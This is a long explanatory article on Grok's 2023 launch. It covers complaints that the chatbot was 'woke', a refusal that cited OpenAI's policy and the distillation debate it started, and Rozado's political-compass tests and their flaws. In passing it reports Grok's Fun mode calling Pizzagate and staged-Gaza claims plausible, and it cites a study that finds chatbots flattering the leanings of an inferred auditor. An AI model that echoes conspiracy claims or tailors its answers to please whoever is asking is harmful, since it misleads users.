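# Grok's 2023 launch and the complaints that it was "too woke"

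## The launch, and the answers Musk's supporters objected to

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. xAI announced it in November of that year. A month later the company opened it to people who paid for the dearest subscription to X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned. Musk had presented the project as an answer to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the company OpenAI, which he considered politically correct. Within days of the release, some of the people most sympathetic to that aim were posting Grok's answers as evidence that it was "woke". The word once meant alert to racial injustice; critics now use it for progressive views on race, gender and diversity that they find overbearing. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business now goes by SpaceX Super Intelligence. It keeps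 its 2023 name below.)

Musk made the case for a rival chatbot in an April 2023 interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson. He complained that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead, which Fortune (2023) reported under its provisional name, TruthGPT. He tied this complaint to a larger fear, saying in the same interview that one path to an AI dystopia is "to train AI to be deceptive" (Zahn, 2023, *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*).

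Conservatives had by then gathered examples of their own. The Washington Times (2023) described users posting ChatGPT's refusals to present one side of disputes over climate change and gender identity. In one widely shared case, it refused to produce a racial slur even to save the world from a hypothetical nuclear disaster. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, OpenAI had said in February 2023 that it told ChatGPT's reviewers not to favour any political group, and that biases were "bugs, not features".

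### How a chatbot comes by its political answers

ChatGPT and Grok each run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, which uses text mostly from the web. The program guesses the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable next time. If most of the pages that discuss a claim about vaccines or immigration reject it, a rejection becomes the more likely continuation, even though nobody wrote that opinion into the program. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to answer as an assistant.

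Fine-tuning teaches it to do so. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. xAI calls these people AI tutors. TechCrunch (2023) reported that Grok was trained on web data up to the third quarter of 2023 and on feedback from the tutors. Politics can enter at this stage deliberately, through the guidelines a company gives its raters, or unintentionally. For example, a rater who prefers the more courteous of two answers about transgender people may also be preferring one side's vocabulary.

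On top of both, the company adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon, and Fortune (2025), reporting on a later version of Grok, noted that such a change can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. Unlike ChatGPT, Grok could also pull in recent posts from X while composing an answer.

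How much a company is to blame for its chatbot's political lean depends on which stage of training produced it. The company chose the lean if it gave its raters one-sided guidelines. If the chatbot picked it up from the public web, the company more or less inherited it, although it also selected the text and could have corrected for the lean. In April, Musk accused OpenAI of training a lean into its chatbot deliberately.

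### What xAI released

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November, introduced a chatbot in the manner of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic science-fiction series, with "a rebellious streak" and a readiness to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". It listed none of those questions. Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, offered some idea of what rivals turned away: ChatGPT's own account of its limits included questions about political bias or propaganda and about conspiracy theories. Musk's publicity was blunter. He called Grok "based", internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions and a term of praise mainly on the right, and joked that he had no idea who could have guided it that way.

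In its announcement, xAI stated a milder aim than Musk's. It wanted tools "useful to people of all backgrounds and political views", and Grok was to "explore and demonstrate this approach in public". xAI described Grok as a very early beta (a test version) and "the best we could do with 2 months of training", and warned that it could still generate false or contradictory information. The announcement mentions AI tutors only in a passage on research plans, about making the best use of their time. It does not describe the guidelines they followed, so readers cannot use it to check whether anyone tried to give Grok a political leaning.

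The wider release began on 7 December. TechCrunch (2023) reported that the next day Musk said it was complete for all American subscribers to Premium+, the $16-a-month tier, and predicted "many issues at first". Subscribers could choose between Regular mode and the default Fun mode, which was more sarcastic and provocative.

### The complaints

The first complaint to spread widely was about transgender women. Know Your Meme's *Conservatives Are Worrying That Elon Musk's 'Grok AI' Has 'Gone Woke'* (2023) traces it to the X account TheRabbitHole84, whose owner asked Grok whether trans women are real women. Grok answered "yes", and the owner said the chatbot might "need some tweaking". WallStreetSilv, a prominent conservative account, shared the exchange and asked whether "woke programmers" had captured Grok.

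That answer may have been blunt partly because of how people asked. Later in December, Whitney (2023), in *I tried X's 'anti-woke' Grok AI chatbot*, asked Grok "Is a trans woman a woman?" several times. The first reply was evasive and mentioned diverse opinions. Later replies grew warmer, ending with the statement that trans women "deserve the same respect, rights, and recognition as any other woman". When Whitney demanded a yes or a no, Grok answered "Yes". Chatbots usually choose each word with some randomness from the likely options, so the same question can produce different replies, and a one-word answer leaves no room to hedge. Other users changed their wording to seek the opposite answer. Know Your Meme relays a mocking post about the conservative commentator Ian Miles Cheong, who pressed for an answer he liked better and eventually rewrote the whole prompt.

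Longer answers on the subject could be more descriptive. The Mary Sue's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot ‘Grok’ Horrifies His Fanboys* reproduces one that calls gender identity a "complex topic" and notes that trans women "identify as women, regardless of their biological sex at birth". Many people who would have answered "no" to the original question could accept the second statement as a description. They might have objected more to the rest of the reply, which advised against taking the word of a man who had named his child X Æ A-12.

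A prominent anti-vaccine influencer asked Grok why vaccines cause autism. Grok replied, "Vaccines do not cause autism," and called the idea a myth that numerous scientific studies had debunked. The influencer complained about the correction, according to Oremus's Washington Post article from about two weeks after the release, *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*.

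Oremus also found subscribers frustrated by answers in favour of diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which employers and universities use to try to recruit and keep people from under-represented groups. Musk had dismissed such programmes as "propaganda". The article describes the answers without quoting them, so it is hard to tell whether Grok recommended the programmes outright or mostly repeated their supporters' arguments. Gizmodo noted that Islam was another source of complaints, but it did not quote the exchange either.

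The broadest complaint came from Jordan Peterson, the socially conservative psychologist and YouTube personality. He posted that he had been using Grok and ChatGPT "a lot as research assistants" and that Grok was "near as woke" as ChatGPT. For people who had subscribed to get away from ChatGPT, this was a more damaging charge than a single bad answer. It was also harder to check, because it rested on his impression from long use. A proper comparison would put the same questions to both programs, as the researcher David Rozado was then doing with political tests. Meanwhile, Grok had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy, which gave users a separate reason to suspect that the two chatbots were related.

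Nearly all of this reached the public as screenshots, which are easy to fake. On 8 December a community note on X (a correction that users write and other users rate) said that one circulating Grok image was satire and had been digitally altered; Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves the text. The Washington Post's own tests are therefore useful evidence. Oremus reports that Grok was still giving the responses in the screenshots that week, even though Musk had by then promised, in reply to a chart of Rozado's results, to move it closer to neutral. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or name the mode. The tests show that the disputed answers were real and that Grok would repeat them. It is unclear how typical they were, since an answer that hedged and annoyed nobody had little chance of going viral.

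Whitney's session gives a slightly wider view because it covered a range of topics, whether or not the answers were embarrassing. Grok often hedged at first. When asked whom it would vote for in 2024, it said the choice would depend on policies, character and leadership, but when told to pick, it chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Asked whether schools should require prayer, it listed pros and cons, then urged caution about students' rights. Asked whether schools should allow prayer, it looked for a balance and suggested a moment of silence. It did not hedge about a wedding photographer with religious objections to a same-sex couple, and suggested that the photographer adjust the lens because "love is love". When Grok took a side in a dispute over values, it was usually the progressive side. However, about a dozen questions from one journalist is a small sample, and Whitney concedes that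 different wording might have changed the tone of the answers.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

The charge of bias covers two different faults here, depending on whether evidence could settle the user's question. Evidence can settle whether vaccines cause autism, and large comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated children have found no link. An answer to such a question is biased if it departs from the evidence, regardless of whose politics the correct answer offends. A reply halfway between the two camps would be wrong. Whitney's question about whether someone stole the 2020 presidential election is of the same kind. Grok answered "No" and referred to the many sources that had debunked claims of widespread fraud, although the X posts displayed with its answer included several from people who insisted that Trump had won.

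A chatbot can be politically biased about factual matters without saying anything false. It might correct one party's myths promptly and the other's reluctantly, or volunteer unflattering facts about only one of them. To show this, a critic would need to ask it matched questions about errors popular on the left and errors popular on the right. The complaints that reached the press in December included no such comparison.

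The question about trans women is different because two people can agree on every fact about a person's body, history and sense of self and still answer it differently. One may use "woman" for a biological sex and the other for a social identity that does not depend on sex at birth. The choice of meaning is tied to disputes about sports, prisons, pronouns and what respect for a person requires. Evidence bears on parts of those disputes, but no study can establish which use of the word is right. A chatbot is therefore biased on this question if it treats one side's position as settled, or hedges about one side's convictions but not the other's.

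Endorsing a diversity programme without qualification means taking a position on both an empirical question and a moral and legal one. A firm can measure whether a programme raises the share of women among its engineers, but people who accept the same figures still disagree about whether the firm should consider sex or race in hiring.

On questions of value, the supporters had a reasonable case. Musk had told them to expect a chatbot free of political correctness, and they had paid for it. On one of the most disputed questions in American politics, it gave them an answer they might have expected from ChatGPT. The answer also fell short of xAI's milder promise that Grok would be useful to people of all political views. A one-word answer to a question that divides those people serves them badly, and "no" would have been just as partisan as "yes". A single word also hides the definition behind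 it, so a reader who disagrees has nothing to argue with. Some users did ask for a yes or a no, but a chatbot can decline a forced choice, and Grok's first replies to Whitney, before the demand for a single word, show that it could acknowledge the dispute.

The complaint is much weaker on vaccines. Musk had promised truth-seeking, even when the truth offended people, which is different from promising conservative answers. A subscriber who objects to an accurate statement about vaccines and autism wants something Musk had not offered, at least not explicitly.

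Many of Musk's critics went further and said that Grok had simply been accurate. The Mary Sue, a pop-culture site critical of him, attributed the anger to Grok "speaking the truth". A 2025 opinion column on NDTV revisited Peterson's accusation and concluded that any bias lay in the truth, not in the bot. This is a good defence of the answers on vaccines and the 2020 election. It is much weaker for the photographer and the lens, where there was no fact to report, and on trans women it works only for someone who already accepts one of the two definitions.

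Grok's answers were not reliably accurate either. Motherboard, Vice's technology desk, tested it shortly after the release and found that Fun mode treated conspiracy theories popular on the right as plausible. Asked about Pizzagate, the long-debunked story of a child-trafficking ring under a Washington pizzeria, it answered that the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle". Asked whether injured Gazans in videos were actors, it said there was some evidence that footage might be staged. Regular mode handled both questions correctly, but its timeline of the war in Gaza included a ceasefire on 11 October 2023 that never happened. These results fit poorly with the views of both the critics who credited Grok with telling the truth and the subscribers who suspected woke programmers. They suggest that an answer's accuracy, and perhaps its apparent politics, depended a good deal on which mode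 was on. Whitney describes both modes but doesn't record which one produced each reply.

### Musk's reply

Peterson argued that modern academic writing was so full of left-wing ideas that language models trained on it were "irrevocably corrupt". He did not blame Musk, whom he trusted, "unlike OpenAI", not to add more virtue-signalling to the product. In the terms above, Peterson thought that pretraining had spoiled both chatbots and that OpenAI had made its own worse in fine-tuning.

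Musk replied to the first half of that by saying that, "unfortunately", the internet on which Grok had trained "is overrun with woke nonsense". By this account, the answers his supporters disliked came from the training data, and no one at xAI had put them there. In April, by contrast, he had blamed ChatGPT's politics on the people who trained it. The later evidence on how xAI tried to change Grok's answers bears on whether web text can explain them.

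He added that Grok "will get better" and that "This is just the beta." He did not say whether better meant more accurate, more even-handed or more conservative. The Washington Post asked Musk and X what they were doing to alter Grok's politics, and whether that amounted to putting a thumb on the scale, as he had accused OpenAI of doing. Neither responded.

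## The refusal that cited OpenAI's policy

On Friday, 8 December 2023, the day after the wider release began, a security tester named Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of Grok declining a request because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". Grok belonged to xAI, so OpenAI's policies did not apply to it. The post quickly drew attention, Ars Technica reported in *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023).

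According to the Daily Dot, Winterbourne had tried to get Grok to modify malware, a request unrelated to politics. Grok replied that "we" cannot help create malware and offered general cybersecurity advice instead. Most chatbot companies would want a refusal there, and this one was odd only because Grok cited OpenAI's policy. The mix-up also occurred outside refusals. When another user asked how to report an answer that seemed redundant, Grok gave the email address of OpenAI's support team.

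The Hindu reported that some users asked whether xAI had illegitimately trained Grok on OpenAI's codebase. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer who had worked on Grok, replied on 9 December that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had "accidentally picked up some of them" while training on web data. He called this a huge surprise, described the fault as "very rare", and promised that future versions would not have it. He also wrote that "no OpenAI code was used to make Grok".

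Babuschkin's reply settles whether the refusal was real, because xAI would hardly have explained a fault that a prankster had invented. However, he denied only that xAI had used OpenAI's code. A company can imitate ChatGPT without that code by collecting ChatGPT's answers and training on them. Babuschkin addressed that possibility only by saying that xAI had "accidentally" picked up ChatGPT's output.

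Winterbourne thanked Babuschkin but disagreed about the frequency, writing that the fault was "not very rare, and occurs quite frequently when involving code creation", and left the rest to people who specialise in language models. Neither gave a count. Both may have been right if Babuschkin was thinking of all requests to Grok and Winterbourne only of requests for code.

The official ChatGPT account quoted Winterbourne's post and added, "we have a lot in common". Musk replied that ChatGPT ought to know, "since you scraped all the data from this platform for your training". Even if OpenAI had trained on posts from X, that would not explain why Grok cited OpenAI's policy.

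### Two routes for OpenAI's name

Babuschkin attributes the refusal to accidental contamination of the training data. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Grok's web data ran to the third quarter of 2023. In between, people posted ChatGPT's answers, including refusals, in articles, forums and code repositories, and xAI collected some of those pages. In pretraining, Grok learned to predict this text, and so learned that an AI's response to a forbidden request often mentions OpenAI. By the time xAI fine-tuned Grok, many of the examples it had seen of an AI assistant were ChatGPT's, so it could still reproduce that pattern where xAI's own examples were sparse.

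Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe the same weakness in general terms in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. A language model has no built-in knowledge of who made it. Unless its developer teaches it an identity in fine-tuning, it may describe itself using whatever its pretraining text associates with chatbots.

The rival explanation is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer writes or collects prompts, sends them to ChatGPT and saves the replies. The developer then fine-tunes a different model on the pairs, as though human tutors had written the answers. This costs far less than paying people to write them. Some prompts will ask for things that OpenAI forbids, and the saved replies to those will be refusals, sometimes with OpenAI's name in them. If nobody filters these out, fine-tuning makes the new model more likely to give the same replies.

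Researchers at Stanford University had shown in March 2023 how well the method worked. They made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest version of Meta's language model LLaMA to follow instructions, using outputs from text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. By December, Ars Technica noted, anyone could download collections of ChatGPT's answers, and WikiHow had an article on how to make one.

xAI could therefore have trained on ChatGPT's answers without ever querying ChatGPT, by using somebody else's collection. It could even have done so without deciding to. An AI tutor who pasted in ChatGPT's answers to save time would have had the same effect. There is no evidence that this happened at xAI, but it shows that "accidental" and "in fine-tuning" are compatible.

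The two explanations imply different patterns in Grok's mentions of OpenAI. If the source was web text, mentions should be rare, scattered and varied in wording, because ChatGPT's answers made up a small part of the web and xAI fine-tuned Grok afterwards. They should be most likely on matters that the fine-tuning barely touched, such as where to send a complaint. Grok's base model should also produce them before any fine-tuning. If xAI fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, mentions should be more frequent, more uniform and concentrated in the kinds of request that those answers covered. For example, if the answers were collected to teach programming, mentions should appear in responses to requests for code.

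That is roughly where Winterbourne saw them. The observation favours distillation only slightly, because programmers post a lot of ChatGPT's output online, and web text could therefore also produce some clustering around code. A security tester also asks for more forbidden code than most people do.

### Willison's objection

The AI researcher Simon Willison told Ars Technica that he was "a bit suspicious" of Babuschkin's account. He had seen plenty of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, that behaved as if they were ChatGPT. In his experience, their makers had invariably fine-tuned them on data generated through OpenAI's programming interface or scraped from ChatGPT. He thought it more likely that Grok's fine-tuning data had included ChatGPT output than that Grok had picked up the behavior by accident from web data.

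Ars Technica also argued that someone would probably have had to train Grok specifically to refuse on OpenAI's behalf. Language models don't usually repeat their training text word for word, so a few stray mentions of OpenAI's policies on the web should not have been enough. This argument is weaker than Willison's because Babuschkin had said that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, not that it held a few stray mentions, and a model can easily pick up a stock phrase that appears thousands of times in its training text.

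Willison was reasoning from cases where the cause was known, which is a good way to judge a case where it is not. But in 2023, small teams that could not afford human tutors very often trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, so nearly every model in such a sample would have had that history, whether or not it caused the confusion. To separate the causes, one would want models that misidentify their maker even though they were not trained on another model's answers.

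Li and colleagues collected cases of chatbots misidentifying themselves. When users asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Google had no obvious reason to train on Baidu's answers, and Chinese web text seems a likelier source of the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3. The study also describes a case much like Grok's. Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it, and sent a user who asked for technical details to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied having rebranded ChatGPT and, much like Babuschkin, blamed the training data, saying that commonly used data contained OpenAI links.

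The researchers then asked 27 models, not including Grok, 77 questions about identity and found that seven misidentified themselves. To find out why, they compared the models' writing, including how often each used different parts of speech. Versions of the same model wrote alike, but the models that had misidentified themselves wrote differently from the others. Li and colleagues concluded that the errors came from hallucination, in which a model produces plausible falsehoods, rather than from copying.

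This helps xAI less than it seems. Such a comparison can expose a company that runs someone else's model under a new name, which was the accusation against iFlytek. It is much less suited to catching a company that trained its own model from scratch and then fine-tuned it on thousands of ChatGPT's answers, because that model could still write differently overall. The study also assumed that developers were acting in good faith.

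By the time of the test, Spark answered every question about its identity with the same prepared introduction. Developers can evidently remove the symptom quickly, whatever caused it. So even if later versions of Grok stopped mentioning OpenAI, as Babuschkin promised, we still would not know which explanation was right.

*STEMMA* (2026) reports that when models named the wrong company as their maker, they mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This fits both explanations, because those companies' chatbots appear most often on the web and are also the most worth copying.

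A direct test for distillation may be possible. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained two sets of comparison models, one on a teacher model's written-out reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They measured how well each set predicted the teacher's reasoning, then checked which set a suspect model resembled. The test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means about a 2% risk of flagging a model that was not distilled from the teacher. The models were small, and Chen and Du knew which teacher to look for. To try something similar on Grok, an auditor would need the December 2023 version and access to the probabilities it assigns to a given text.

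### What OpenAI's terms forbade

The cause also mattered for contractual reasons. The 14 March version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) barred customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also contains this ban. If xAI had sent prompts to ChatGPT and trained a rival chatbot on the replies, it would have done what the clause prohibits. A company that only scraped public web pages has a better defence, since the terms apply to people who use OpenAI's services.

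A downloaded collection falls somewhere between the two. The terms also give users ownership of the output they generate. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that users may therefore share it under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions do not apply to whoever downloads it. This is a blogger's interpretation, not a court ruling. Still, Babuschkin's explanation exposed xAI to the least trouble, which is a reason to want evidence beyond his word, but not to think he was lying.

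### Musk's testimony in 2026

The question came up again in court on 30 April 2026, when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, cross-examined Musk. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, was suing the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for allegedly betraying its original non-profit mission. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* gives its reporter's best record of the exchange. Savitt asked whether Musk knew what distillation was, and Musk defined it correctly. Savitt then asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI. Musk said that "generally all the AI companies" do. When Savitt suggested that this was a yes, Musk answered, "Partly."

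Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development. Musk replied that using other AIs "to validate your AI" was standard practice. This second answer added little, because validating a model can mean checking its answers against another model's rather than training it on them.

News outlets read the admission with varying confidence. WIRED's headline includes the word "seemingly", and Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reported that xAI had done so "to some extent". TechCrunch, in *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*, treated it as confirmation of what people in the industry had long assumed about American companies. The admission is strong evidence as far as it goes, because Musk was a witness in his own lawsuit and the answer was awkward for him and useful to his opponent.

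But in the exchange that WIRED recorded, Musk didn't specify a version of Grok or a date. xAI had released several generations of Grok by then, and "partly" could refer to some of the models or to some of the data behind any one of them. The testimony makes distillation a more plausible explanation of the 2023 refusal, because it shows that xAI was willing to train on OpenAI's outputs at some point. Ready-made answers would also clearly have been useful to a new company with two months to train a chatbot. None of this shows that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs in 2023, and contamination from the web could also have happened.

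### From wording to politics

If Grok learned from ChatGPT's answers, it could have picked up any political slant in them along with OpenAI's name. A model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies about immigration or gender learns their length and politeness, but also which claims they make and which side they treat more warmly. It can also learn what to refuse, which would have been awkward for a chatbot that xAI advertised as willing to answer questions its rivals rejected. Peterson's complaint that Grok was nearly as woke as ChatGPT and Winterbourne's screenshot would then have the same cause.

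This is an inference, and the closest support for it concerns the style of a much later Grok. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which company's model had written each. The best detectors attributed most of the texts by Grok 4.7 to OpenAI's GPT models, and two found several of GPT's typical traits in Grok's writing. A separate statistical analysis of style also pointed to GPT, which makes it less likely that the detectors were just guessing a famous name. Desai and colleagues connect the result with Musk's testimony and note that a model can inherit the style of the company it learned from. They did not test whether a model also inherits political opinions.

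If xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers, how much of ChatGPT's politics Grok picked up would depend on which answers xAI used. Answers about programming, for example, contain few political opinions. The two chatbots might also have agreed for other reasons, such as similar web text or tutors with similar preferences, and their similar scores on Rozado's political tests are not enough to identify the cause. Researchers could test this more cleanly by fine-tuning two copies of one base model, one on ChatGPT's answers and the other on answers written by people, and asking both the same political questions.

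Musk claimed that Grok got its politics from the web. If xAI had fine-tuned Grok on ChatGPT's answers, some of those politics would instead have come from the choices in OpenAI's training that he had condemned, and xAI would have introduced them itself.

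## David Rozado's political tests of Grok

Jordan Peterson based his claim that Grok was nearly as woke as ChatGPT on his impression of the two. David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave both chatbots the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that places the taker on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. He had been giving ChatGPT political quizzes since soon after its release. On 8 December 2023 he posted a chart of the results. Both chatbots landed close together in the left-libertarian quarter, and Grok appeared somewhat further left, as Business Insider India reported in *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023).

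Rozado called the results anecdotal and noted that other political tests put Grok less far to the left. When he asked Grok to explain its answers, its position on the compass moved toward the centre. The Russian state outlet RT headlined its story *Musk’s AI as ‘far left’ as ChatGPT* (2023), but the labels it reported from other quizzes, such as "establishment liberal", suggest a position nearer the Democratic Party mainstream. Overall, Rozado judged that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?*.

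Musk first replied that the chart exaggerated the situation, but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". In a second reply, he called some of the test's questions "outright ridiculous" and complained that many had no nuance, Business Insider India reported. His examples included the statements that first-generation immigrants can never fully integrate and that whatever benefits the most successful corporations ultimately benefits everyone. Rozado said Igor Babuschkin of xAI also contacted him within minutes of the original post with questions about his method.

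Musk's two replies are somewhat inconsistent, because a chart made with a bad test would give xAI no reason to change anything. By promising a change at once, Musk more or less accepted that Grok leaned left and disputed only how far.

### How answers become a position

The 62 propositions cover six topics, including the economy (14 propositions), personal social values (18), religion and sex. One example is "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each, the taker must choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no neutral option. The website then calculates an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and +10. A negative economic score means left, and a negative social score means libertarian.

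The test's makers keep its scoring secret, citing a "strict policy against releasing this information", according to *The Political Compass*, an encyclopedia article on the test. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website, recorded the scores, and looked for weights that would reproduce them. Weights fitted to 322 of the sets predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points, so the reconstruction is very close to the actual scoring.

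The scoring turned out to be simple addition. Eighteen propositions count toward the economic score and 43 toward the social score, and none counts toward both. The economic score, for example, is

economic score = c + p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₈

where c is a constant and each p is the number of points attached to the answer chosen for one economic proposition. The remaining proposition, on whether a free market needs restrictions on monopolies, has no effect at all. Debevc and colleagues checked it by hand and got the same scores whichever option they chose. An earlier reconstruction by other researchers had assigned 17 propositions to the economic axis and 45 to the social one, but *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same split of 18 and 43.

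Both axes are 20 points long, but each economic answer affects the score more. Going from one extreme option to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by only 0.47. If a chatbot that scores −4 on both axes switches from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing with three right-wing economic propositions, its economic score rises by 3 × 1.11 = 3.33 points, to −0.67. Changing three of its 62 answers therefore moves it from clearly left-wing almost to the centre. It would have to reverse about seven answers to move as far on the social axis.

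Most changes of answer are smaller than that. The table also shows the effect of moving from "disagree" to "agree", assuming for simplicity that the four options are evenly spaced.

| Change | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, strongly disagree to strongly agree | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| One answer, disagree to agree | about 0.37 points | about 0.16 points |
| Full reversals needed to move 4 points | 4 | 9 |
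| Disagree-to-agree changes needed to move 4 points | 11 | 26 |

This puts a rough limit on what Musk's examples could explain. The proposition about corporations is presumably economic, and switching from one extreme answer to the other on the most heavily weighted economic proposition moves the score by 1.38 points. One ridiculous question could therefore shift Grok noticeably on the chart, but moving a centrist chatbot well into the left-wing half would take several, all shifting the score in the same direction.

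### The study of 24 chatbots

Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado ran a much larger study, which he reported in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). He gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, including Grok, and ran every test ten times on each chatbot. This produced 2,640 completed tests, compared with the handful used for the December chart.

A script put each question to the chatbot in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. It placed a neutral opening before the question, listed the allowed answers and added a closing that asked for a choice. For each question, it picked the opening and closing at random from 18 openings and 28 closings. Chatbots often reply in sentences instead of naming an option, so Rozado used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to match each reply to an allowed answer. He checked 119 of these matches himself and agreed with 93%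 of them.

Some chatbots refused to choose, usually by claiming to have no political preferences. On average, 11% of replies were unusable, and for GPT-4 the figure was 33%. When a chatbot refused, the script repeated the question up to ten times. If that failed, it left the answer blank or, on the three tests that don't allow blanks, picked one at random. It picked at random only 105 times in 96,240 questions.

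On the Political Compass Test, the 24 chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, well inside the left-libertarian quadrant. The standard deviation was about 1.7 points on each axis. Most of the other tests also put the chatbots left of centre. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrists and showed no significant economic lean. Rozado could not explain the difference and wrote that it called for more investigation into the validity of such tests.

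Rozado's charts show Grok as a point, but his text gives no separate coordinates for it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that the left-of-centre result applied to Grok too. In *How Chatbots became Political*, an essay for the New York Times, Mowshowitz (2024) reported that Grok's Fun mode came out as a "Democratic Mainstay", more liberal than the median model. In the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters, that label describes loyal and fairly moderate Democrats. However, a chart legend in Rozado's preprint names Regular mode. The mode matters because Vice's reporters had found that the two could answer the same political question very differently.

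The larger study also makes it less remarkable that Grok scored near ChatGPT in December. Chatbots from many companies were in the same quarter of the compass, so Grok could have scored there without any special connection to OpenAI. Rozado considered whether other companies' chatbots had picked up ChatGPT's politics by being trained on its answers, but thought it would be surprising if all of them had.

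Maxim Lott, who runs a website that regularly gives the Political Compass Test to chatbots, got a similar result. He wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions* that as of 2023 every major AI was economically left-wing and relatively libertarian on social questions. *AI Political Bias Tracker*, published by the partisan right-wing outlet The National Pulse, lists Grok among the chatbots he covered. Lott's results make it unlikely that a mistake in Rozado's scripts explains the finding, but they don't rule out a fault in the test, because Lott used the same one.

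### Were the questions to blame?

Years before Musk criticized the test as badly written, a writer in The Daily Telegraph complained that many of its questions were "very irritatingly phrased" and impossible to answer properly with only four options.

Musk's two examples show how the phrasing could distort a result. One says that immigrants can "never" fully integrate, and the other that what suits the largest corporations is "always" good for everyone. A moderate conservative might well reject both because of those words, and the test would presumably count both answers as moves away from the right. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) classified 36 of the test's propositions as right-leaning and only 20 as left-leaning. A chatbot that rejects all sweeping statements will therefore reject more right-wing ones than left-wing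 ones, which moves its score to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel draw the opposite conclusion from the same count. Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, and Törnberg and Schimmel report the same tendency in language models. On this test, that tendency pushes the score to the right, so they find a left-wing score even more convincing. Their argument holds for a chatbot that tends to agree. Finding out which way the imbalance pushed Grok's score would require counting how often it agreed and disagreed.

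The lack of a neutral option is a more serious problem for chatbots. Röttger and colleagues gave the propositions to ten models, not including Grok, without requiring them to choose an answer. Five of the models gave one valid answer or none, and even the most compliant gave valid answers only about three quarters of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that the model had argued both sides in 63 of them, which is roughly the nuance that Musk found missing from the test. Most earlier studies had dealt with such replies by adding an instruction to pick one option. Röttger and colleagues tried several versions of this instruction, including one that warned that the questioner would otherwise lose their job. How often a model complied depended heavily on the version.

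Grok, too, had hedged in Whitney's informal test until told to pick, and then chose Biden over Trump. Since it could have picked Trump, the forced choice shows which way Grok leans when pressed, but a user who accepts its first answer never sees that.

Rozado has some evidence that the pressure to choose mattered less than this suggests. He repeated his study without the closing request for a choice and with a couple of technical settings changed. The chatbots' scores hardly moved, although unusable replies rose to 20%. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he nevertheless accepted that forcing a model to choose from set answers does not reflect how people normally use one.

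Röttger and colleagues also changed the wording around the propositions while keeping the meaning the same. When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each proposition, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Mistral, a small open model, moved about as far, but its economic score was more left-wing with "perceives". Each shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test makers' chart for the 2020 election. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. Shifts of this size are not surprising, given how much a few answers affect the score.

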